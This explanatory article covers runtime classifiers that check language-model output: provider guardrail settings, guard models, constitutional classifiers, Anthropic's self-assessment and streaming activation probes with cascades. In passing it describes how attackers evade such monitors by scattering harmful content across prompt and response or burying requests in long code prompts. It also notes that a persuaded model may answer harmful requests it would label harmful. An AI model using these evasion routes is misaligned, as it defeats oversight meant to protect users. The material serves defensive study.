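# Classifiers that check language model responses at runtime, and the automated decisions that depend on them

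## What is a response classifier, and where does it sit?

A response classifier is a system that scores a language model's output against a policy, either alone or with the conversation that led to it. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to decline harmful requests. This training doesn't always work, so many services also run a classifier on the response, often before the user sees any of it. The classifier is usually built with machine learning too. According to BlueDot Impact, which offers courses on AI, developers show a model many examples of two kinds of text, and it learns to sort new text into one kind or the other.

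The consequences of a classifier's decision vary widely. If it wrongly removes an answer from a chat window, the user may simply rephrase the question. The same kind of error can also cause someone to lose an account, or leave an employer or a benefits office without the summary it expected of an applicant's file.

### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks it how many painkillers are too many. Two firms are involved in producing the answer. The provider supplies the language model, and the deployer, here the pharmacy, builds the model into a service.

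A check can sit on the customer's prompt as well as on the model's answer. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this arrangement for a set of filters that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells to deployers. The system first compares the prompt with every policy the deployer has switched on, in parallel to save time. If it finds a violation, it discards the model's run and sends the customer a message the deployer configured in advance. If the prompt passes, the system checks the model's answer too. A clean answer goes through unchanged. Otherwise the system replaces the answer with the configured message or, if the problem is sensitive information, can mask that information and let the rest through. AWS charges the deployer for both checks and the model's run, even if the answer is blocked.

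A response classifier evaluates what the model wrote, while a check on the prompt can only predict what the model might write. The pharmacy's customer may be a worried parent or a person in danger, and either could ask the same question. The difference shows up in the answers, since one might give the number of an emergency line and another a lethal quantity. But some answers can't be evaluated alone. "Yes, about twice that" could be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before it, so an exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt.

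Chatbots also tend to show text as the model writes it, so a check that waits for the full response may come too late. The system can instead check the response in pieces. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the system holds back one or more chunks of text until it has scanned them, which causes some delay. AWS also offers an asynchronous mode.

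Classifiers can sit in more places when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a search engine or a customer database. Microsoft lists four points where its filters can run: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks exist only for agents and are still in preview. A deployer can leave them out without noticing, because a set of filters assigned to an agent completely overrides the set on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's filters check the user's input and the final output for violent content but don't check tool calls.

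OpenAI puts classifiers further upstream still. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system of classifiers that check the Astra model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. The company also trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers against misuse, and looks for abuse outside the live conversation. A response classifier is thus seldom the only safeguard, so a harmful answer that reaches a user has usually got past several.

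### From policy to decision

When a filter "blocks" an answer, several separate steps are involved. The policy defines what counts as a violation. The score is the number the classifier gives a response under that policy. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system raises a flag when the score passes it. The action is what the service then does with the text: withhold it, mask part of it, send the request to another model, or just attach a note. The decision affects a person or a case, for example by closing an account or denying an applicant an interview.

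Google's *Safety and content filters* illustrates most of these steps with the scores of a blocked response. The filter scores each response under four headings (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content), giving each heading two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the probability of harm and one for its severity. For dangerous content, the blocked response scored 0.95 on probability ("high" on Google's scale) and 0.43 on severity ("medium"). For hate speech, it scored 0.11 on probability ("negligible") and 0.28 on severity ("low"). A deployer can set the filter to block from "high", "medium" or "low" upwards, and under the default method either number can trigger the block. By Google's stated rule, a deployer who had chosen "low" for every heading would therefore have got a second flag, for hate speech, from the same scores.

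The "low" threshold is the strict setting, which confuses people. In another of Google's examples that uses it, the deployer told the model to be as mean as possible, and the user asked for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The answer scored 0.72 for harassment, which counts as medium, so the filter suppressed it. A "high" threshold would have let it through. Google defines harassment as abuse that targets another individual, but this answer targeted the universe.

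It also matters which score the threshold applies to. Google's other interface for the same family of models applies it only to the probability that content is unsafe. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might score as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may well find the second more severe.

Providers mostly own the classifier and its harm categories, and deployers adjust the thresholds within limits. According to *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of Microsoft's portal, every customer can set the threshold to low, medium or high, separately for prompts and responses, with medium as the default. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the harm filters off or to have them annotate without blocking. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on recent Gemini models but keeps some protections,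 such as those for child safety, that no deployer can change. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keeps more control. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model and each category of harm, and deployers mainly decide what happens after a block.

Control over a threshold is less useful if the classifier itself changes. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically and advises deployers to keep testing, so a pharmacy that tuned its settings in spring could see different flags in autumn even if it left those settings alone. Google doesn't alter the configurable filter of a model version it has already released.

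What happens when a monitor flags a task can depend on how the user reaches the model. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI notes that a task stops if it runs through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Decisions about people happen outside the filter. A provider decides whether to close an account. An employer or lender decides about its applicants, and a score for dangerous content does not measure anyone's suitability for a job.

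### Four ways to get no answer

To the pharmacy's customer, a missing answer looks much the same whatever caused it. There are four common causes:

- **Model refusal.** The model itself declines, in ordinary text. To the pharmacy's software this is a normal, successful answer.
- **Classifier block.** A separate classifier stops the response or withholds it.
- **Rejected input.** The system turns the prompt away before the model answers, because of its content or because the request fails some other validation check.
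- **Technical failure.** A server breaks down, or the deployer has sent more requests than its contract allows. The content has nothing to do with it.

Providers' labels and status codes can make classifier blocks hard to recognise. Anthropic's API labels a classifier block a "refusal", although the model itself hasn't refused. The block arrives under status code 200, which web services use to report success, so a deployer who monitors only error rates won't see it, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns. In the interface that Google's safety settings cover, a blocked prompt and a blocked response both return error 400. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from October 2024, lists error 400 for a blocked prompt but code 200 with a special label for a blocked response. A deployer who switches providers and keeps the old error handling will misread some responses.

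The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Retrying makes sense after a server error, but Anthropic cautions that after a classifier block, sending the same request to the same model usually produces another block. The company therefore offers fallback, in which another model receives the request and answers instead. Only a classifier block triggers automatic fallback. If the first model is overloaded, the deployer receives the error. A request that fails validation needs correcting, and a model refusal may need only a clearer question.

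Other outcomes resemble these four but are distinct from them. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes answers cut off at a length limit and empty answers that occur when the model treats its turn as already complete. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells deployers to discard the resulting fragment. In the pharmacy, for example, a reply about painkillers might stop after the dose and before the warning.

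The opposite problem is that an unchecked answer can look checked. According to that October 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or too slow, the response is sent anyway, with an error message in the accompanying data. Such a response is "not evaluated", but a customer reading the answer can't distinguish it from one that was checked and found clear.

### What the classifiers look for

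Harmful content is the most familiar target. Microsoft's filters cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, which are close to Google's four categories. Some of Anthropic's categories are narrower, such as cyberattacks and biological harm. Anthropic also includes help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. A policy can cover whatever its author chooses. BlueDot says that filtering in general helps enforce a set of rules but doesn't help decide what those rules should be.

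Other classifiers look for unsupported claims, which can appear even in polite responses. Microsoft's "groundedness" check, still in preview, compares a response with source documents the user supplied and looks for statements that don't match them. It can't catch a false claim about anything those documents leave out.

Classifiers also look for personal data, such as home addresses and social security numbers, and for copied text, such as song lyrics or code from public repositories. Microsoft runs these two checks only on the response, which makes sense because it is normal for a customer to type in her own address but not for a chatbot to produce someone else's. Google labels responses it blocks for sensitive personal data separately from those it blocks for copying, which it calls "recitation", so a deployer can distinguish these blocks from each other and from blocks for harm.

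Refusals are an unusual fifth target. A model's refusal is ordinary text with no label, so a deployer who wants to know how often its chatbot turns customers away needs a way to recognise refusals, such as a classifier. Microsoft's list of risks for its filters does not include refusals. From here on, the main case is harmful content, which has the most published evidence.

### Right and wrong flags

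A classifier can err by missing a harmful response or by flagging a harmless one. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes 10,000 responses and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and flags 90 of the harmful responses and 99 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful responses it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags, is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Its flag rate, the share of all responses it flags, correctly or not, is 189 out of 10,000, or just under 2%.

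All four describe the same classifier. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for a product whose flags are wrong slightly more often than they are right. A stricter threshold will normally catch some of the 10 harmful responses the classifier missed, but also flag more than 99 harmless ones.

Providers don't always publish figures of this kind, but Anthropic gives a hint of them in its prices. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for some classifier blocks even when the model has written nothing. These charges apply to blocks for biological harm, competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic explains that these are the categories where, as of September 2026, it measures "low volumes of false positives". Blocks over cyberattacks, which legitimate security work can also trigger,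 are free if they come before any output. Outsiders can use these prices to get a rough idea of which flags the company trusts. But a volume is a count, like the 99 in the table, and they can't calculate a false-positive rate or precision from it without the other cells.

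## How does a classifier judge a response?

The accuracy of a flag depends first on how the classifier turns text into a score. Some classifiers are small models that output a few numbers, while others take a whole policy as input and generate a written argument before they output a verdict.

### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. It condenses a response into a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. For each category of harm, the classifier multiplies those numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

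$$s_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot h + b_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$h$ is the list of numbers for the response, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and a constant for category $k$. The classifier learns both from labelled examples. Like Google's filter, it scores each category separately, so the scores needn't add up to 1. Detoxify, an open-source classifier of this type, gives separate scores for threats, insults and obscenity, among other categories.

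An encoder takes little compute to run because it is small and reads the text only once. But its policy exists only in its weights. If the pharmacy from the last section wanted to catch advice on giving human painkillers to pets, it would have to collect examples of such advice and retrain the classifier. The only explanation a reviewer gets for a score of 0.72 is the name of the category.

### Guard models and the word "unsafe"

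A guard model is a full language model that acts as a classifier. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is an early example. It receives a single text containing an instruction, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, and the exchange between user and chatbot. It then predicts the next word, as any language model does. Meta trained an existing model further on labelled examples (fine-tuning) so that this word is "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", the model lists the numbers of the violated categories.

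The score comes from the moment before the model writes that word. At that point it has assigned a number, called a logit, to every word in its vocabulary, and it converts these logits into probabilities. The probability of "unsafe" serves as the score:

$$s = P(\text{unsafe} \mid c, x, y) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

In this formula $c$ is the list of categories, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response and $z_v$ the logit of word $v$. After fine-tuning, almost all the probability falls on the two permitted words, so the score is close to $\sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$. If the two logits are equal, the score is 0.5. If the logit of "unsafe" is higher by 2, the score is about 0.88. A service that uses only the word the model writes in effect applies a threshold of 0.5. Reading the probability lets a service choose a different threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.9.

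Because the categories are part of the input, a deployer can edit them without retraining the classifier. To teach Llama Guard to follow the list it was given, Meta removed the violated category from some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". The pharmacy could therefore add a line about pets and test it, though the classifier will probably apply it less reliably than categories that resemble the ones in training.

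Judging a response also requires knowledge of the subject. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assigned value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking how to misrepresent what the assets are worth, and a general-purpose guard model may not detect this. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a guard model for finance, medicine and law because of failures like this.

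### Models that read the policy each time

Some classifiers take a written policy from the deployer as input, along with the text to check. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download. The model works through the policy step by step and then gives a verdict. The deployer can read its reasoning.

A policy of this kind can include definitions, exceptions and borderline cases that would not fit in a category description. The pharmacy could write that its chatbot may repeat the dose printed on the packet but may not work out a dose from a child's weight. If a pharmacist later decided this was too strict, the pharmacy could change the sentence, and the new rule would apply from the next response. The classifier usually gives no probability to set a threshold on, so deployers also rewrite the policy to make the classifier stricter or more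 lenient.

A reasoning model uses more computation than a guard model because it may write several hundred words before giving its verdict, while a guard model needs only one word. OpenAI itself cautioned that reasoning models can be too slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. A deployer might therefore save the reasoning model for difficult cases.

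A reviewer can use the classifier's written reasoning to find the relevant sentence in the policy and the passage that supposedly breaks it, and then compare the two. However, a language model can generate a plausible explanation that had little to do with its verdict.

### Training from a written constitution

Classifiers that learn their policy in advance need many examples of text that breaks it. Hardly any examples exist for the most serious harms, such as chatbots explaining how to make nerve agents, and nobody would want to collect a large archive of them. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic instead generated examples from a written set of rules, which they called a constitution.

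Anthropic's researchers began with rules for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In their example, a recipe for mustard is acceptable but a recipe for mustard gas isn't. They included rules about harmless text because a classifier that had seen only dangerous chemistry might learn to flag all chemistry. A language model then wrote prompts and responses to fit each rule. The researchers added versions of these examples that were reworded, translated or recast in the style of known attacks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the content whatever its form. Finally, they fine-tuned two classifiers on the labelled examples, one for prompts and one for responses.

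If a new danger appears, the developer adds a rule, generates more examples and trains again. This takes longer than editing a policy that the classifier reads at runtime, but it doesn't require people to write thousands of examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the first version's extra computation at 23% and its refusal rate at 0.38% of real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from Anthropic. They considered both figures an obstacle to wider use.

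*ExpGuard* describes how one set of synthetic training data was made. Choi and colleagues gathered technical terms from Wikipedia and, after several rounds of filtering, kept 2,646 that at least two of three human reviewers had approved. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmful prompts around each term. They drew harmless prompts on the same subjects from Wikipedia articles, so that the classifier wouldn't treat every sensitive term as a warning sign. An older Mistral model wrote the harmful answers, because older models comply more readily with bad requests, and a newer Google model wrote the refusals. After the team added general conversations from public collections, the training set had 56,653 examples, of which 26,903 were prompts paired with responses.

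The labels came from language models too. Three models from different developers each wrote out their reasoning and assigned every example to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". Choi and colleagues kept an example only if at least two of the three chose the same category. They therefore discarded a text that all three models labelled harmful if each put it in a different category. The rule removed 4.8% of the specialised examples.

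This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes some of the ambiguous text that a classifier will receive in use. Agreement between three models doesn't prove that they are right, since they may have learned the same mistake from similar data. Choi and colleagues chose models from different developers to reduce that risk, and had human experts label the 2,275 examples in their test set.

### Why the prompt matters

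One *ExpGuard* example concerns jury selection. The response reads like routine advice to a young lawyer, suggesting a list of open-ended questions for potential jurors so that their answers reveal bias. But the prompt had asked how to keep people with diverse viewpoints off the jury, so the dataset labels the exchange harmful. Some lawyers may dispute that label, since both sides in a trial try to get jurors who favour them, but nobody could assess it without reading the prompt as well as the response.

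In a medical example from the same dataset, the response explains how to give a patient a nutrient solution, and lists a sterile syringe and other equipment in the tone of a nursing manual. The solution is meant to go into a vein, but the instructions put it somewhere else, which risks infection and injury. A classifier needs to see the question to catch the jury case, but a reader with medical training could spot this error from the response alone. A classifier that misses it may therefore need more medical knowledge.

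An exchange classifier judges a response in the context of its prompt. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the classifier first reads the prompt alone, then scores each new portion of the response, together with everything before it, as the model writes. It replaced an earlier pair of classifiers, one of which saw only prompts and the other only responses. Attackers had been able to exploit that division because they generally disguise harmful content or scatter it so that no part looks harmful by itself.

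The exchange classifier needed no special training. The classifier that the researchers had trained on prompts also worked on whole exchanges. Testers paid to break the system found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the earlier pair of classifiers. The new system used about 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the responses.

Context can also show that a response is acceptable. A list of phrases that phone fraudsters use looks suspicious unless the prompt shows that a bank wants it for staff training. However, the user can lie in the prompt about who is asking and why. An exchange classifier has to avoid being misled by such lies, which don't reach a classifier that reads only the response.

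### Anthropic's self-assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a method that carries this reliance on context further. With self-assessment, the model that answered the user also labels the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how it works. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction that asks the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with an assessment that states:

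- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, such as one that may break Anthropic's usage policy
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

The user doesn't see the self-assessment. Business Today, an Indian business magazine, reports that it marks conversations for investigation and doesn't block anything. Anthropic leaves blocking to its other safeguards. The system has been running since June 2026, covers a large part of Claude's traffic, and comes with every model since Claude Fable 5.

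Anthropic wanted better monitoring because people have used its models in real attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations. Many steps in such a campaign could look like ordinary security work if a classifier checked them one at a time.

A separate classifier has to read the conversation from the beginning, but Claude has just read it and the results are still in memory (in the KV cache), so the only extra work is to read the instruction and write the assessment. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali newspaper report that credits India Today, puts this at about 10 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) and less than 2% more computation. Ten tokens wouldn't be enough for all five items, so the figure presumably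 describes the usual case, in which there is no problem to explain.

The newspaper compares this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16% for OpenAI's. The comparison with Anthropic is out of date, because Cunningham and colleagues had already cut the compute used by their exchange classifier to about a fortieth. They did this with probes, which read the guarded model's internal activations, and a cascade, which sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. If the original exchange classifier used 50% more compute than a system with 23% overhead, a fortieth of that is roughly 1%. Self-assessment may therefore use no less compute than Anthropic's best blocking system, but it checks for a much wider range of harms, since Cunningham and colleagues trained their system to detect only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

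On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that were high-priority. Its false-positive rate was 1%. Business Today correctly reports the 78% as a share of the other classifier's flags, but Prothom Alo reports it as a share of harmful conversations, which Anthropic didn't claim.

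The published figure can be far from the true recall. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The costlier classifier also flags 1,000, but only 800 of those are harmful, so it misses 200 harmful conversations. Self-assessment flags 780 of the same 1,000, so the published figure is 78%. At worst, those 780 include all 200 wrong flags, and self-assessment misses the same 200 harmful conversations as the costlier classifier. It then catches 580 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, a recall of 58%. At best, all 780 are harmful and self-assessment also catches the 200 that the costlier classifier missed, a recall of 98%.

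The false-positive rate has the same weakness if the costlier classifier's verdicts also determined which conversations counted as harmless. Any misuse that self-assessment caught and the other classifier missed would then count as a false positive. Anthropic says that such catches are one of the method's main benefits, and that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone the method found more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material or related abuse connected with a single customer, which Anthropic then reported to law enforcement.

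**New kinds of harm.** Anthropic's researchers also removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data and tested the model on them. It still caught 90% of them, according to Prothom Alo. So what Claude learns when Anthropic trains it for this task seems to extend beyond the examples. However, any large language model has already learned about fraud and hacking from other text, so a harm that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

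**Robustness.** Prothom Alo also reports results from Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests. Attackers succeeded 79% of the time with no safeguard, 54% with self-assessment alone, and 25% with a separate safeguard that could block harmful activity as it happened. Self-assessment doesn't block anything, so an attack presumably counted as a failure if the system flagged it. Anthropic accepts that self-assessment isn't enough against skilled attackers.

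These results bear on the main objection to self-assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that if a user has talked the model into helping, the same model then decides whether anything went wrong. A separate classifier may be less intelligent, but the user has not spent the conversation persuading it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with independent controls. His description of the alternatives as brittle keyword filters is less fair, because Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers from Claude Haiku, which is itself a language model.

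There are two answers to the objection. The first is that a more capable model should be a better judge, so a method that uses the guarded model should improve with every release, while a separate classifier falls behind unless someone replaces it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post on an online forum, argues more generally that spotting misuse is itself a capability, so stronger models could catch subtler problems. The second answer is that persuading a model to do something isn't the same as persuading it that doing so is harmless. The same post finds that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", its term for consistency between what a model labels as harmful and what it refuses to answer. This inconsistency is a fault in a chatbot, but it means that self-assessment can flag a harmful exchange even when the model has answered the question.

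How much it helps depends on whether the user's persuasion affects the assessment as well as the answer. The drop from 79% to 54% suggests that it often doesn't. But attackers still succeeded in more than half of the tests, and the separate safeguard did much better, which supports O’Shei's preference for having both.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Cost | Changing the policy | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
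| Small encoder | Low: a small model reads the text once | Collect new examples and retrain | A score for each category |
| Guard model | Moderate: a language model reads the exchange and writes a few words | Edit the category list; unfamiliar harms may need retraining | The category violated |
| Classifier trained from a constitution | 23% extra computation in the first version, far less since | Rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain | Usually just a score |
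| Policy-reading reasoning model | High: it may write hundreds of words for each verdict | Edit the policy text | Written reasoning |
| Self-assessment | Under 2% extra computation | Anthropic controls it | Type of harm, priority and one sentence |

Developers can combine these designs. Training from a constitution is a way of making examples, and a developer could use them to train an encoder or a guard model. Any of the separate classifiers can also read the prompt along with the response, if its developer allows for it.

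For the pharmacy, the main question is who controls the policy. It can write its own rules for a guard model or a policy-reading model, but not for self-assessment, which Anthropic uses to find misuse and which sends its explanations to Anthropic's reviewers. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong dose of a legal painkiller may not break Anthropic's usage policy. If the pharmacy wants to catch that answer before the customer reads it, it needs its own classifier, fast enough to work while the chatbot is still writing.

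## How can a response be judged while it is still being written?

A classifier that works while the chatbot is writing has to judge unfinished text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a guard model from the company Astroware, gives the example of a response that opens with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The rest could be a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure, and only the procedure would justify stopping the response.

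### The prefix problem

A prefix is the part of a response that the model has written so far. Training examples rarely have a label for each prefix. In Anthropic's data, for instance, one label covers the whole exchange.

Suppose two of the pharmacy's training examples begin "Paracetamol is safe at the dose on the packet, but". One continues with advice to ask a pharmacist, and the other with the amount that would kill an adult. If the developer applies the label of the whole exchange to every prefix, this opening counts as harmless in the first example and harmful in the second. Cunningham and colleagues explain that ordinary training then pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, even though the opening itself is harmless.

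A single wrong score partway through can cut off a harmless response, because the service normally stops the response at the first flag. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming classifiers, uses the same rule in its tests and counts a response as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. Every token therefore adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false flag, a harmless response of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of being cut off. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the real figure would be lower, but long responses are still at greater risk than short ones.

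### A probe that scores every token

Anthropic's solution starts with a probe. As the guarded model processes a token, each of its layers computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe turns these into a probability with the same formula as a small encoder:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and constant. The probe uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed to write the response, while an encoder has to process the text itself. Those numbers reflect the prompt and everything written so far, so the probe scores the exchange up to that point, not just the latest word. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer because probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

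The raw score $z_t$ can jump from one token to the next. The pharmacy's chatbot might write that a mouthwash kills bacteria, and the probe might give "kills" a high score. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the raw scores of the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

In deployment they use a running average instead, which mixes each new score into the previous average:

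$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$$

This is more convenient because the system stores only one number per conversation, whereas the 16-token average needs a list of recent scores.

The table below applies both averages to invented scores. Ordinary text scores −4, $\alpha$ is 1/8, and the system blocks a response when the averaged score rises above 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The first three rows come from the mouthwash answer, and the rest come from another answer in which a harmful passage follows ordinary text.

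| Token | Raw score | 16-token average | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −4 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| "kills" | 6 | −3.4 | −2.8 |
| The token after "kills" | −4 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Harmful passage, 1st token | 3 | −3.6 | −3.1 |
| Harmful passage, 7th token | 3 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Harmful passage, 10th token | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Without smoothing, the classifier would have stopped the mouthwash answer at "kills", because a raw score of 6 is a probability of 0.998. With smoothing, neither average gets close to 0 in that answer. The tokens in the harmful passage score only half as high as "kills", but their scores stay at that level, so the running average passes 0 at the seventh token and the 16-token average passes it at the tenth.

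Both too little and too much smoothing are harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a running average with $\alpha$ set to 1/2. In the example, that setting would raise the average from −4 to 1 at "kills" and block the answer. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens, and worse results with much shorter or much longer windows.

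Even a well-chosen average reacts late. Both versions in the table would miss a harmful passage of six tokens. Lenin and colleagues reject window averages for this reason and note that the weakness is easy to overlook because most test sets contain few very short harmful answers. Their own classifier raises a flag if one token has a probability of at least 0.975, or if two in a row reach 0.70. This rule can catch a one-word answer, but it would also have blocked the mouthwash answer at "kills".

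Which error is worse depends on the harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are far longer than ten tokens, so Anthropic loses little by waiting for steady evidence. But when a pharmacy customer asks how many tablets are too many, the harmful part of the answer may be a single number, so waiting could let it through.

### Training without punishing the opening

Smoothing deals with spikes, but the probe still has to learn from labels that cover whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues handled this by changing how much each token counts in training. Normally every token contributes equally to the loss, the total error that training tries to reduce. They instead gave token $t$ the weight

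$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

and multiplied it by the usual penalty for the gap between the probe's probability and the label. The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the tokens with the highest scores.

If the opening of the harmful paracetamol answer has a smoothed score of −4 and the passage about the lethal amount has a smoothed score of 3, a token in that passage counts $e^7$, or about 1,100, times as much as a token in the opening. The probe can therefore keep scoring the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears.

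Every token in a harmless answer should score low. If one scores high, it receives nearly all the weight and the penalty is severe. This weighting suits a streaming classifier, because one false flag is enough to end the response. The researchers considered weighting tokens by the size of their score regardless of sign, but that would have penalized the probe for giving strongly negative scores to a response's harmless opening.

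Smoothing and weighting were tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people who were trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Each improved the probe on its own, and the probe worked best with both.

### The cascade and its cost

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues worked out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they took to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

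$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

A separate language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. Doubling both the number and the width of the guarded model's layers would quadruple the probe's operations, but the classifier would still need about 5,000 times as many.

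At that price a probe can check everything. In the system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores each exchange as the response appears. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic. It then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

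Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier, which is the larger model, gives it −3. The final score is −0.25, so with a threshold of 0 the response continues. If the probe's score were 4, the final score would be 0.85 and the response would stop, even though the larger model classified the exchange as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues keep the probe's score even after a more capable model has read the exchange, because the two make different mistakes. The probe's ranking of attack attempts agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This is probably because the probe uses the chatbot's activations, while the classifier uses only the text.

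Because escalation doesn't block anything, the probe can escalate exchanges on weak evidence. In a month of real traffic, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them, the final flag rate was 0.05%, and fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged.

The researchers compared the compute used by four successive systems, setting the first to 100:

| System | Relative compute |
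|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 |

Only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8 came from the cascade. A newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut the second stage's compute to about a third.

The drop from 27.8 to 3.5 is easier to trace. In the cascade of two language models, the first was about a third the size of the second and checked all traffic, while the second checked about 10% of it. The first model therefore used about 0.33 units of compute for every 0.10 used by the second, or 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute lowers 27.8 to about 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% lowers that to 3.5, the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

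Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model judges the rest. In Anthropic's system, the probe alone can clear an exchange but not block it. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers estimated that such a cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

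Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts, and note that they didn't investigate flagging a response partway through. Their results still show that averaging scores over a long text can hide a harmful part. They hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of computer code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of these requests, because the harmless tokens vastly outnumbered the harmful ones. A probe that took the highest point of a running average missed under 2%, but flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the hidden requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

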